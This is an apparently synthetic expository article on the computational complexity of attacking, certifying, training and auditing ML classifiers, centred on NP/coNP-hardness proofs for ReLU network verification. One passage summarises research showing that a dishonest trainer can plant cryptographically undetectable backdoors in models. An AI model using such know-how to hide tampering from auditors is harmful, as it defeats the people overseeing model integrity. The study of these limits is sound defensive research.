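# Computational complexity and the robustness of machine learning models

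## Robust classifiers, hard problems and proofs: the background

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixels of an image, and returns a label. It is robust at an input if small changes to that input, even carefully chosen ones, do not change the label. Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size of its instances. Researchers use it to study how much computation it takes to fool a model, to prove that a model cannot be fooled, to train a model that cannot be fooled, and to detect whether someone has tampered with a model.

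### Adversarial examples and robust error

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model answers wrongly. To make "slightly" exact, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, attach to every input x a set U(x) of inputs that the attacker may put in its place. This is the perturbation set. A common choice is the box of all points that differ from x by at most ε in every coordinate. For data that arrive as random pairs (x, y) of an input and its true label, the robust error of a classifier h is

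Pr [ h(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x) ].

An input x counts as an error if the classifier mislabels any point in the perturbation set U(x). If U(x) contains only x, the formula reduces to the ordinary error rate.

The formula is appropriate only if ε is small enough that the true label is the same throughout U(x). If ε is large enough, an attacker can turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 7, and the classifier should then change its answer. Some researchers therefore call a changed input adversarial only if its true label is unchanged. This stricter usage appears in a footnote to *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018).

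A linear classifier gives a simple example of the effect. Suppose it computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ and answers "yes" when the score is positive. At x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6) the score is 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the answer is yes. Now let an attacker change each coordinate by at most ε = 0.05. He lowers the coordinates with positive weights and raises the others, which gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.25, 0.65). The score there is 0.9 − 0.45 + 0.75 − 1.3 = −0.1, so the answer flips. These changes lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, which is the largest reduction possible. The classifier is therefore robust at this point exactly when ε is below 0.3/8 = 0.0375. If the attacker is instead limited by Euclidean distance, the threshold is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, about 0.07 here. *Mathematical theory of deep learning*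 (2024) concludes that small perturbations suffice whenever the score is tiny compared with that length.

The trick can have a much larger effect with thousands of inputs than with four. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that with n inputs and weights of average size m, the score can move by εmn, which grows with n even though no single coordinate moves by more than ε. They trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images perturbed with ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Random noise of the same size does far less, because its effects on the score cancel on average. Training on noise does not help much either. A small neural network that misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial images still misclassified 86.2% after training with random noise,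 but only 17.9% after training on adversarial images. These figures are old, and the 17.9% measures resistance to one quick attack, whereas the robust error counts every point of the box, including those that no known attack has reached.

### ReLU networks and the robustness query

For a linear classifier, a single sum gives the attacker's best move and, if that move fails, proves that no attack can succeed. Neural networks are harder to analyze. Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks, in which each unit computes z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts from a network with one input that computes max(0, 2x + 1), which is zero up to x = −0.5 and then rises in a straight line. A network used for classification computes one score per class and picks the class with the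 highest score.

A robustness query consists of a network, an input x₀ with its label y₀, and a perturbation set. The question is whether the network outputs y₀ for every input in the set. In *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, Li, Xie and Li (2020) state this as a minimisation problem. For each other class, they minimise the score of y₀ minus the score of that class over the perturbation set. If all these minimums are positive, the answer to the query is yes.

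Two units are enough to make the minimisation awkward. Let the score be max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − 0.2, which equals |x| − 0.2, and let a positive score again mean yes. Around x₀ = 0.5 with ε = 0.8, the attacker may use any x from −0.3 to 1.3. An attacker who treats the network as linear follows the slope at x₀ down to the end of the interval, x = −0.3, where the score is 0.1 and the attack fails. The score at the other end is 1.1, so both endpoints get the right answer, but every x between −0.2 and 0.2 gets the wrong one. These inputs surround x = 0, where one unit switches off and the other switches on.

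Once the on/off state of every unit is fixed, the network is linear, and standard methods find the minimum margin quickly. But a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Many of these patterns may be impossible inside a small box, and much of the practical work on verification goes into ruling them out many at a time.

### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a polynomial, such as n² or n³, in the length n of the instance. P is the class of yes/no problems that have such an algorithm. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every yes answer has a short proof, meaning one of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. coNP is the class in which every no answer has such a proof.

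Deciding whether a perturbation box contains an input that the network misclassifies is a problem in NP, because any such input proves that the answer is yes. Anyone can check this proof by confirming that the input lies in the box and running the network on it once to see the label. If a misclassified input exists, at least one has a short description, provided that a tie counts as an error. This is because the misclassified inputs for a fixed on/off pattern of the network's units fill a region with flat sides, and a corner of that region can be described briefly. The robustness query asks whether the box contains no misclassified input, so it belongs to coNP, and a counterexample is a short proof that the answer is no.

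A yes answer can be proved by going through all the on/off patterns and bounding the margin in each, but this proof may be exponentially long. No known style of proof stays short for every robust network. Most complexity theorists expect that none exists, which amounts to conjecturing that NP and coNP are different. This would imply the more famous conjecture that P and NP differ, which is also unproved. Many regard that conjecture as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*.

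Theorists lack proofs that problems are hard outright, so they compare them with one another, usually with 3-SAT. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true/false variables or their negations by "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause true. For the clauses (a or b or not-c), (not-a or c or d) and (not-b or not-c or not-d), setting a and c true and b false works, whatever d is. If a list contains all eight clauses that can be made from a, b and c by varying the negations, no assignment works, because each of the eight possible assignments violates one clause. One can check eight assignments by hand, but an instance with three hundred variables has 2³⁰⁰ possible assignments.

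A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation of instances of A into instances of B that preserves the answer, so a fast algorithm for B yields a fast one for A. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP reduces to it. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so any problem in NP that 3-SAT reduces to is also NP-complete. Finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete, and the robustness query is coNP-complete. Li and colleagues, like much of the literature, loosely call exact verification NP-complete. This obscures the point that matters for certificates, which is that the short proofs guaranteed by NP are proofs that a network is *not* robust.

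### Hard somewhere and hard at random

Completeness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm for the robustness query fails on some networks and inputs. Completeness leaves open how often training produces such networks.

Average-case hardness is a stronger property, and it is defined only relative to a probability distribution over instances. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) explains that a problem is hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on a set of instances that has noticeable probability. Defining "fast on average" by the mean running time is unreliable, because a change of machine can turn a polynomial mean into an exponential one. For example, if an algorithm takes n² steps on every n-bit input except one, where it takes 2ⁿ, its average over all 2ⁿ inputs is about n² + 1. On a machine that squares all running times, the exceptional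 input takes 4ⁿ steps and raises the average above 2ⁿ. The definition that Leonid Levin proposed in the 1980s avoids this problem by allowing long runs if they are rare enough. The probability of needing more than T steps must be at most a polynomial in n divided by some fixed power of T.

Cryptography needs average-case hardness because users draw their keys at random. In 1979 Adi Shamir considered a system whose attacker needs an enormous amount of time on a third of the keys and very little on the rest. The attacker's average running time is huge, but the system is worthless. Nobody has managed to derive hardness for random keys from P ≠ NP alone. Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that a wide class of reductions, those that fix all their queries in advance, cannot do this for NP-complete problems unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which few theorists believe. For certain problems about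 lattices (regular grids of points in high-dimensional space), solving random instances is as hard as solving the worst instances of a related problem, but those related problems are not known to be NP-complete.

### Tools from cryptography and learning theory

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on random inputs. Given f(x) for a random x, any polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible probability of finding an input that f maps to the same value. "Negligible" means smaller than 1/p(n) for every polynomial p, once the input length n is large enough. Multiplying two large random primes is a familiar candidate. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but whether the converse holds is unknown. Bogdanov and Trevisan note that no cryptographic task is possible without one-way functions.

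Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time test that takes a sample and answers 0 or 1 has the same probability of answering 1 on both, up to a negligible difference. The distributions themselves may be very far apart. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that is computationally indistinguishable from a truly random one. If it turns n bits into 2n, it can produce at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible strings, so an observer with unlimited time could list them all and recognise the output, but a polynomial-time observer cannot. One-way functions are enough to build such generators.

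They also suffice for digital signatures. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a signature scheme by three algorithms. One generates a secret signing key and a public verification key, another signs a message with the secret key, and the third checks a signature with the public key. The scheme is secure if somebody without the secret key cannot sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their choice.

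PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is the standard theory of learning from examples. A learner is given a class of classifiers, a tolerance ε (different from the ε used for perturbation size) and a failure probability δ. From random labelled examples, it must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier whose error is within ε of the best in the class. For ordinary error, this is possible exactly when the class has finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that accept all numbers above some threshold have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but can never accept the smaller of two points and reject the larger.

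Replacing ordinary error with robust error changes the theory even when computing time is ignored. Montasser and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension 1 and a perturbation set for which no learner that must output a member of the class can learn robustly, however many examples it sees. They also proved that a learner free to output other classifiers can robustly learn any class of finite VC dimension, though sometimes from a number of examples exponential in that dimension. These results concern only the number of examples. A class that needs few examples may still have no fast learning algorithm, and this distinction matters a good deal for robustness.

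### Who has to do the computing

Hardness is neither good nor bad for robustness until one says whose problem is hard.

| Task | Whose computing power is limited | If the task is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: find an adversarial example | The attacker's | The defender gains |
| Certify: prove that there is none | The verifier's; the proof must hold against an unlimited attacker | The defender loses |
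| Train: find a robust classifier | The learner's; the attacker is usually unlimited | The defender loses |
| Audit: find out whether somebody planted a backdoor | The auditor's, and also the planter's, who however holds a secret key | The defender loses |

Attacking and certifying are more closely related than they appear in the table. An attacker with a fast, exact algorithm for the robustness query could use it to find an adversarial example, by repeatedly halving the box and keeping a half that contains a counterexample. A defender who relies on adversarial examples existing but being infeasible to find therefore cannot also have fast, exact verification of that model.

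That kind of defence is possible in principle. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, used digital signatures to construct learning tasks on which a computationally unlimited attacker succeeds far more often than a polynomial-time one. Conversely, they proved that if the data distribution can be sampled efficiently, any non-negligible gap between the two attackers' success rates yields problems in NP that are hard on average, so worst-case hardness alone cannot support the defence.

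*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* gives the difficulty of training as one possible reason that known classifiers are vulnerable. The data may be sufficient to identify a robust classifier even though no feasible computation can find it. This explanation doesn't require the attacker to have any special power.

The audit differs from the other tasks in that the model's own maker is the adversary. A backdoor is a hidden property that lets whoever planted it change the model's answer on inputs they choose. Goldwasser and colleagues showed, under cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can produce a model in which every input has an adversarial example and which no efficient test can tell from an honestly trained, robust one. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor planted only through the labels of poisoned training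 data cannot have this cryptographic protection, because a defender with as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can rerun the training and recover the rule. Kaneko's argument does not cover backdoors that enter through the weights or the randomness of training.

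## Deciding whether a ReLU network is robust around one input

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a verifier of the same name and states that the problem it solves is NP-complete. Given a ReLU network and linear inequalities on its inputs and outputs, the problem is to decide whether some input satisfies the input inequalities while its output satisfies the output inequalities. In a search for a counterexample to robustness, the input inequalities describe the perturbation box, and the output inequalities require a rival class to score at least as high as the correct one. The network is robust if the answer is no for every rival class, which is why the robustness query is coNP-complete.

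The statement is correct, but each half of the original proof had a gap. Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and closed both gaps in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, and their repairs show what makes the problem hard.

### Why the problem is in NP

Katz and colleagues argued that one can guess a violating input, run the network on it and check the result. But their argument did not rule out a network whose only violating inputs have exponentially many digits, too many for a short proof. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each unit is on or off, which takes one bit per unit. For a unit with weighted sum z and output y, the guess "on" adds the constraints z ≥ 0 and y = z, and the guess "off" adds z ≤ 0 and y = 0. All the constraints are then linear, and linear programming finds a solution in polynomial time or shows that none exists.

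The earlier score was max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − 0.2 on the interval from −0.3 to 1.3, where a score of zero or less is an error. If we guess that the first unit is on and the second off, the constraints reduce to x ≥ 0 and x − 0.2 ≤ 0. Every x from 0 to 0.2 satisfies them and is therefore a counterexample.

The expanded version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), adds that the original guess works after all, because a network with any violating input has one with few digits. The argument also gives an algorithm that solves at most 2ᵏ linear programs for a network with k ReLU units, which is manageable for small k no matter how many inputs the network has. The hardness therefore comes from the number of units that can switch, not from the infinite number of points in the box.

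### Turning a formula into a network

For the other half of the theorem, one has to translate 3-SAT formulas into networks. Katz and colleagues represent true by 1 and false by 0, and compute "not x" as 1 − x. For a clause whose three literals (variables or negated variables) have values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is. The sum over m clauses equals m exactly when the assignment satisfies all of them.

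This works when the inputs are 0 or 1, but an attacker may also choose fractions. For example, the formula with all eight clauses on a, b and c is unsatisfiable, but if every variable is ½, every literal is also ½, every clause sums to 1.5, and the network outputs 8, as if the formula were satisfiable. To exclude such inputs, Katz and colleagues added a small circuit for each input that computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. They believed that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 would pass, but the circuit outputs 0 at x = ½, so ½ passes too. Sälzer and Lange point out that for ε up to ½, every x between 0 and 1 passes.

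Their replacement uses two ReLU units to compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues also repaired this half of the proof, in a slightly different way, in a later version of their paper.

Sälzer and Lange then showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their network adds up |xᵢ − ½| over the n variables and subtracts max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) for each clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most n/2 and reaches n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1. The subtracted terms are then all zero only if every clause has a true literal. So the output can reach n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The problem also stays hard if every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, for any positive rational c and d, although that construction needs eight layers.

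### A network with four units per clause

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a network whose maximum output counts satisfied clauses. Its one hidden layer has four ReLU units for each clause. Three are literal units, one for each literal in the clause. The unit for a literal with value q computes max(0, q − ½) and has output weight 2/3. The fourth is an overflow unit, which computes max(0, (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3 − 1/3) and has output weight −1, so that a second or third true literal doesn't increase the clause's contribution to the output.

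| True literals in the clause | Literal units add | Overflow unit subtracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

At inputs of 0 and 1, the output is therefore one third of the number of satisfied clauses. Soltanalian proves that fractions never do better, so that over the whole unit box

maximum output = (m − u) / 3,

where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number that any assignment leaves unsatisfied.

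The proof is short. Write δ for the distance from a variable to the nearer of 0 and 1. A literal unit, after multiplication by 2/3, contributes exactly (q − δ)/3. For example, q = 0.7 gives δ = 0.3, and both expressions equal 0.4/3. Adding the four units of a clause gives

min(average of q₁, q₂, q₃; 1/3) − (δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃)/3,

so a clause earns at most 1/3 and pays for every fractional variable in it. Now round each variable to the nearer of 0 and 1. If the rounded assignment makes a clause false, each of its literals was closer to 0 than to 1, so q = δ for all three. The payment then cancels whatever the clause earned, and its total is at most 0. All other clauses have a total of at most 1/3. The rounded input earns exactly these upper limits, so rounding never lowers the output.

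In the earlier formula with all eight clauses on a, b and c, every assignment violates exactly one clause. The network for this formula has 32 units, and its maximum output is therefore 7/3, which it reaches at every corner of the box. At the fractional point (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), the output is only about 0.93. Replacing the clause (a or b or c), which is false when all three variables are false, with a second copy of (not-a or not-b or not-c) gives a satisfiable formula of the same size. The input (0, 0, 0) now satisfies all eight clauses, and the output there is 8/3.

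To turn both networks into robustness queries, let the classifier raise an alarm when the output exceeds 5/2, and take x₀ = (½, ½, ½) with ε = ½, so that the perturbation set is the whole unit box. At x₀ both networks output −4/3, so neither raises the alarm. The first network is robust because its output never exceeds 7/3, but the second is not robust. A certificate of robustness for the first network is a proof that its eight clauses cannot all be satisfied at once. The same holds for every formula with m clauses if the threshold lies between (m − 1)/3 and m/3, so short certificates for all robust networks would give short proofs of unsatisfiability for all unsatisfiable formulas.

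A smaller ε doesn't by itself make the problem easier. If the box around x₀ shrinks by some factor, multiplying the first-layer weights by the same factor and adjusting the biases gives a network that takes the same values on the smaller box as the original did on the larger one. Going from ε = 0.5 to ε = 0.01, for example, makes those weights 50 times larger.

As a check, Soltanalian built networks of 72 to 188 units from 18 random formulas and maximised their outputs with a general-purpose solver. The results agreed with the formula up to rounding error.

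### Settling for an approximate answer

Even approximating the distance to the nearest adversarial example is hard when distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates this distance within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n on every network with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. The logarithm is about 7 for a thousand neurons and 14 for a million. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can always give a lower bound within a factor of two of the true distance, which would be accurate enough for many purposes. The theorem doesn't cover other ways of measuring perturbations, and it doesn't rule out algorithms whose approximation factor grows faster than the logarithm.

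Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating a network's largest output over a region within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. The reason is easiest to see for networks without constant terms. They output 0 when all inputs are 0, so their maximum over a box around that point is either zero or positive, and telling these cases apart is already NP-hard. An approximation within any factor would tell them apart, because any multiple of zero is zero.

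That argument depends on the special role of zero, so it gives little information about additive errors. Combining Soltanalian's network with a theorem that Johan Håstad proved in 2001 gives a bound on them. If every clause has three different variables, a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. Håstad showed that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction slightly above 7/8. Soltanalian uses 9/10 as that fraction. With m clauses, the network's maximum output is then m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 3m/10 for a formula of the second kind, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below m/60 unless P = NP. For 6,000 clauses, such an algorithm would have to distinguish a maximum of 2,000 from one of at most 1,800.

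Another way to certify robustness uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. If the score exceeds the threshold by s and the constant is L, no perturbation smaller than s/L can change the answer. Froese and colleagues show that computing L is NP-hard for one hidden layer, and that approximating it is NP-hard for two or more. They also found that one version of the constant can be computed in polynomial time for a restricted class of networks that compute only convex functions of the input.

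These theorems limit the accuracy that a fast algorithm can guarantee. Such an algorithm may still return a lower bound that is correct on every network and tight on many, but without a worst-case guarantee of how tight it is.

### Few inputs

The formulas above need one network input per variable, so the hard networks have many inputs. For a network with few inputs, an algorithm can divide the input space into pieces and solve a linear program in each. Each unit in a single hidden layer switches at a flat boundary, and n flat boundaries cut d-dimensional space into at most about nᵈ pieces. A network with ℓ layers, counting the output layer, and n units in each hidden layer has at most about n to the power (ℓ − 1)d pieces. This is polynomial in n for fixed d and ℓ, but the exponent grows quickly. With one hidden layer of 100 units, the bound is about a million pieces for three inputs and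 10²⁰ for ten. For a controller network with five sensor inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units each, it is about 10⁵¹.

A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of n, with a running time such as 2ᵈ × n². Problems with such algorithms are called "fixed-parameter tractable". Theorists believe that the hardest problems in each level of a hierarchy of classes, W[1], W[2] and so on, have no such algorithm. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether an ℓ-layer network has a positive output anywhere is W[ℓ − 1]-hard in the number of inputs, which answers a question that had been open for one hidden layer. They also prove that, for a fixed number of layers, the exponent of n must grow in proportion to d if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This hypothesis is the conjecture that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Under it, visiting every piece is close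 to the best possible method.

The construction for one hidden layer starts from a graph problem. Each node has one of k colours, and the problem is to decide whether you can pick one node of each colour so that every two picked nodes share an edge. The network has only k inputs, one for each colour, however large the graph is.

1. Give each node its own whole number, choosing the numbers so that no two pairs have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13 have this property.
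2. For each colour, use three ReLU units per node to build a narrow spike that reaches height 1 when the input for that colour equals the node's number and falls to zero within 1/8 of it.
3. For each edge, use three more units to build a spike in the sum of two inputs. It reaches height 1 when they add up to the sum of the numbers at the edge's ends.
4. Add up all the spikes.

Suppose the red nodes are 1 and 2, the blue nodes are 4 and 8, and the only green node is 13. If the edges 1–8, 1–13 and 8–13 exist, the input (1, 8, 13) hits three node spikes and three edge spikes (at 9, 14 and 21), so the output is 6. Without the edge 8–13, the spike at 21 disappears and the output at that input drops to 5. In general, the maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if a suitable choice of nodes exists, and at least 1 lower if none does. An algorithm that handled networks with few inputs much faster than piece-by-piece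 search would therefore find small cliques in large graphs much faster than anyone expects is possible.

The problem is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers can grow, because each layer can fold the line again and double the number of linear pieces.

### Noise in the weights

The hard networks so far depend on exact numbers. Soltanalian's literal units, for instance, all switch at exactly ½. Real weights come from a noisy training process, and perhaps a little noise destroys these alignments and makes verification easy. The simplex method for linear programming is a precedent. It takes exponential time on some contrived instances but performs well in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this good performance by *smoothed analysis*, in which an adversary chooses an instance, random noise then perturbs every number in it, and the running time is averaged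 over the noise.

Soltanalian applies this to verification. An adversary chooses a network with weights and biases between −1 and 1. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) is added to each weight and bias, and the results are rounded to a fixed number of binary digits and clipped to the range from −2 to 2. The verifier receives the noisy network and must answer correctly every time. If some exact verifier had polynomial expected running time for every network the adversary could choose, NP would be contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with error probability at most 1/3. Most theorists consider this about as unlikely as P = NP.

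An ordinary reduction is too sensitive to noise in the network's parameters to prove this. If the best assignment to a formula leaves only one clause unsatisfied, the maximum output is 1/3 below that of a satisfiable formula, so a threshold halfway between them has a margin of 1/6 on each side. The network has about 14 parameters per clause, and their combined noise soon exceeds that margin as the formula grows. The proof therefore needs a margin that grows with the formula.

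1. *Widen the gap.* Start from Håstad's formulas, in which an assignment can satisfy either all the clauses or at most 90% of them. The maximum output is m/3 or at most 3m/10. A threshold of 19m/60 leaves a margin of m/60 on either side.
2. *Bound the damage from each parameter.* Inputs are at most 1 and output weights at most 2, so moving a hidden unit's weight or bias by t moves the output by at most 2t, wherever in the box the input lies. The factor is 1/2 or 2/3 for the output weights and 1 for the output bias. All the factors together add up to at most 23m.
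3. *Compare the noise with the margin.* Gaussian noise has an average size of about 0.8σ. The output therefore moves by at most about 0.8 × 23m × 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 0.009m on average, and the margin is about 0.017m. For 6,000 clauses these figures are 54 and 100.
4. *Bound the bad luck.* The total is a sum of many independent contributions, so it rarely strays far above its average. Soltanalian shows that the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). Copying the formula 64 times ensures that m is at least 64, which makes this probability less than 0.04%.
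5. *Solve the formula.* Build the network, add the noise, and run the supposed verifier for 100 times its expected running time. It fails to finish in time with probability at most 1%, and imperfect sampling of the noise adds at most another 1%. The verifier's answer thus reveals which kind of formula one started with, with a total error far below 1/3.

Soltanalian also used copies of the eight-clause network to measure how much noise the bound in step 2 can tolerate. As the number of copies rose from 1 to 128, the tolerable noise stayed near 0.0011 when every copy contributed to the margin, but fell from 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when only one did.

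The method works with any reduction whose margin grows in proportion to the total influence of its parameters, not just the four-unit construction. Soltanalian sketches another based on cutting graphs into two parts. The result appears in a single-author technical report, which acknowledges substantial use of language models in exploring the proof and drafting the text. The formula for the maximum output is easy to check by hand. The noise theorem is more complicated and deserves more caution until others have checked it, though each step uses a standard tool.

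The noise is also small, about one two-thousandth of the largest weight the adversary may choose. Soltanalian did not try to find the largest noise level for which the theorem holds, so stronger noise might still make verification easy. But stronger noise might also change whether the network is robust, in which case a fast verifier for the noisy network would be of little use for checking the original.

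### Narrow networks and repeated use

Verification also remains hard for narrow networks. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove that it is NP-complete for networks with four inputs and at most four units in each hidden layer, if the number of layers can grow. They derive this from a stronger result about networks that feed their output back in as the next input, as when a neural controller steers a machine step by step. The problem is to decide whether some starting point in a box leads to a forbidden region within T steps, and its difficulty depends heavily on how T is specified.

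- If the length of the instance grows in proportion to T, the problem is NP-complete.
- If the instance gives T in binary, so that a few dozen digits allow an astronomical number of steps, the problem is complete for NEXP, the analogue of NP with exponentially long proofs.
- If there is no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm solves the problem at all.

Unlike the other results in this section, the last two rule out polynomial-time algorithms unconditionally, because NEXP-complete problems provably have none. For NP-complete problems, this is still a conjecture.

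In the proof, the network simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, whose memory is a tape of zeros and ones. The network has to store this tape in a few real numbers. Following an idea from the 1990s, Bournez and colleagues write the tape as a base-4 fraction, with the digit 1 for a zero and 3 for a one, so the tape "one, zero" becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. This leaves a gap between valid codes that start with 1 and valid codes that start with 3, so a continuous function can distinguish them. Binary fractions would not work, because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number and because reading the first digit would require a sudden jump, which no ReLU network can make.

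Most points of a perturbation box are not valid codes, however, and an attacker could start from one of these and reach the forbidden region by accident. The network cannot first turn every point of the box into a valid code, because a continuous function can do that only by turning them all into the same one. Instead, the network uses its fourth coordinate as a flag that rises above zero as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit and never falls back. The forbidden region contains only points where the flag is zero, so invalid starting points cannot count as solutions.

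The simulation needs exact arithmetic because it stores the whole tape in the digits of two numbers. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, Bournez and colleagues prove that a version of the problem that tolerates small errors in the output is NP-complete at width six.

### Trained networks

All these theorems concern the worst case, and their proofs use networks built from a formula, a graph or a Turing machine. Networks from ordinary training may well be easy instances of the problem.

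Katz and colleagues gave early evidence for this in the same paper that states the hardness theorem. They verified properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. One property was that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Their algorithm temporarily lets units violate the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when necessary, rather than going through every on/off pattern. Many units never needed a split. These networks are small by current standards. Soltanalian notes that verification competitions have since recorded continuing progress and large differences in difficulty between benchmarks.

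One likely reason some instances are easy is that many units never switch between on and off inside a small box. A unit that stays on throughout the box is linear there, and one that stays off contributes nothing, so a solver only has to guess whether each remaining unit is on or off. If 20 units out of 10,000 can switch, solving about a million (2^20) linear programs answers the query, and often far fewer are enough. In Soltanalian's network, by contrast, every literal unit switches at the centre of the box. Training can favour networks with few switching units or wide margins, but no theorem here guarantees that it produces them.

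None of these theorems establishes average-case hardness for trained networks. Even in the noise theorem, an adversary chooses the network before any randomness is added.

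## What fast relaxation-based certificates can and cannot prove

Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm settles every robustness query, but a fast algorithm can still prove that many networks are robust. The usual method replaces the network with a relaxation, an easier problem that allows everything the network can do and possibly more. If the relaxed problem has no counterexample, the network has none either, so the calculation is a certificate of robustness. If the relaxed problem has one, the query stays open, because the counterexample may not be possible in the real network.

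### Intervals and triangles

The simplest relaxation, interval bound propagation, keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each unit. It computes these bounds layer by layer, starting from the ranges of the inputs. If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, then a − b lies between −1 and 1, and max(0, a − b) lies between 0 and 1. This takes very little computation, but it ignores how the quantities depend on each other, so it also gives the range from −1 to 1 for a − a, which is always 0.

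The triangle relaxation keeps more information. Suppose the weighted sum z of a ReLU unit ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive. Over this range, the graph of y = max(0, z) is a bent line, and the smallest convex region that contains it is the triangle

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Only units that can switch between active and inactive need a relaxation. With the relaxation, all the constraints are linear, so linear programming finds the largest output they allow. The range of inputs to each unit, which determines whether it can switch, comes from smaller linear programs for the earlier layers or from bounds that take less computation.

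Take f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x for x between −1 and 1, where ReLU(z) means max(0, z). The first two terms always add up to x, so f is zero everywhere. Interval bounds treat the three terms separately and only prove that f is at most 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. For the triangle relaxation, call the outputs of the two units p and q. Both weighted sums range from −1 to 1, so p is at most (x + 1)/2, while q is at least 0 and at least −x. This gives

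f ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(0, −x) − x,

which is largest at x = 0, where it equals 1/2. The relaxation allows p = 1/2 there, although the real unit outputs 0. If a classifier raises an alarm when f exceeds 0.3, it is perfectly robust, but the triangle relaxation can't prove it.

Splitting the range at x = 0 makes the triangle relaxation exact. Between 0 and 1, the first unit is always on and the second is always off, so p = x, q = 0 and f = 0. The other half works the same way. Branch and bound automates such splits. Interval bounds gain less from splitting. On a piece of width w next to zero, they prove only that f is at most w, so no finite number of pieces makes them exact.

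The triangle relaxation can't certify any of the networks that encode 3-SAT formulas. With every variable at ½, each literal unit actually outputs 0, but the relaxation allows ¼. The four units of a clause then contribute ⅔ × ¾ − 1/6 = 1/3, the same as for a true clause. The relaxation therefore gives an upper bound of 8/3 for both of the earlier eight-clause networks. This is above the alarm threshold of 5/2, so the relaxation can't certify the robust one, whose true maximum is 7/3.

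### The convex relaxation barrier

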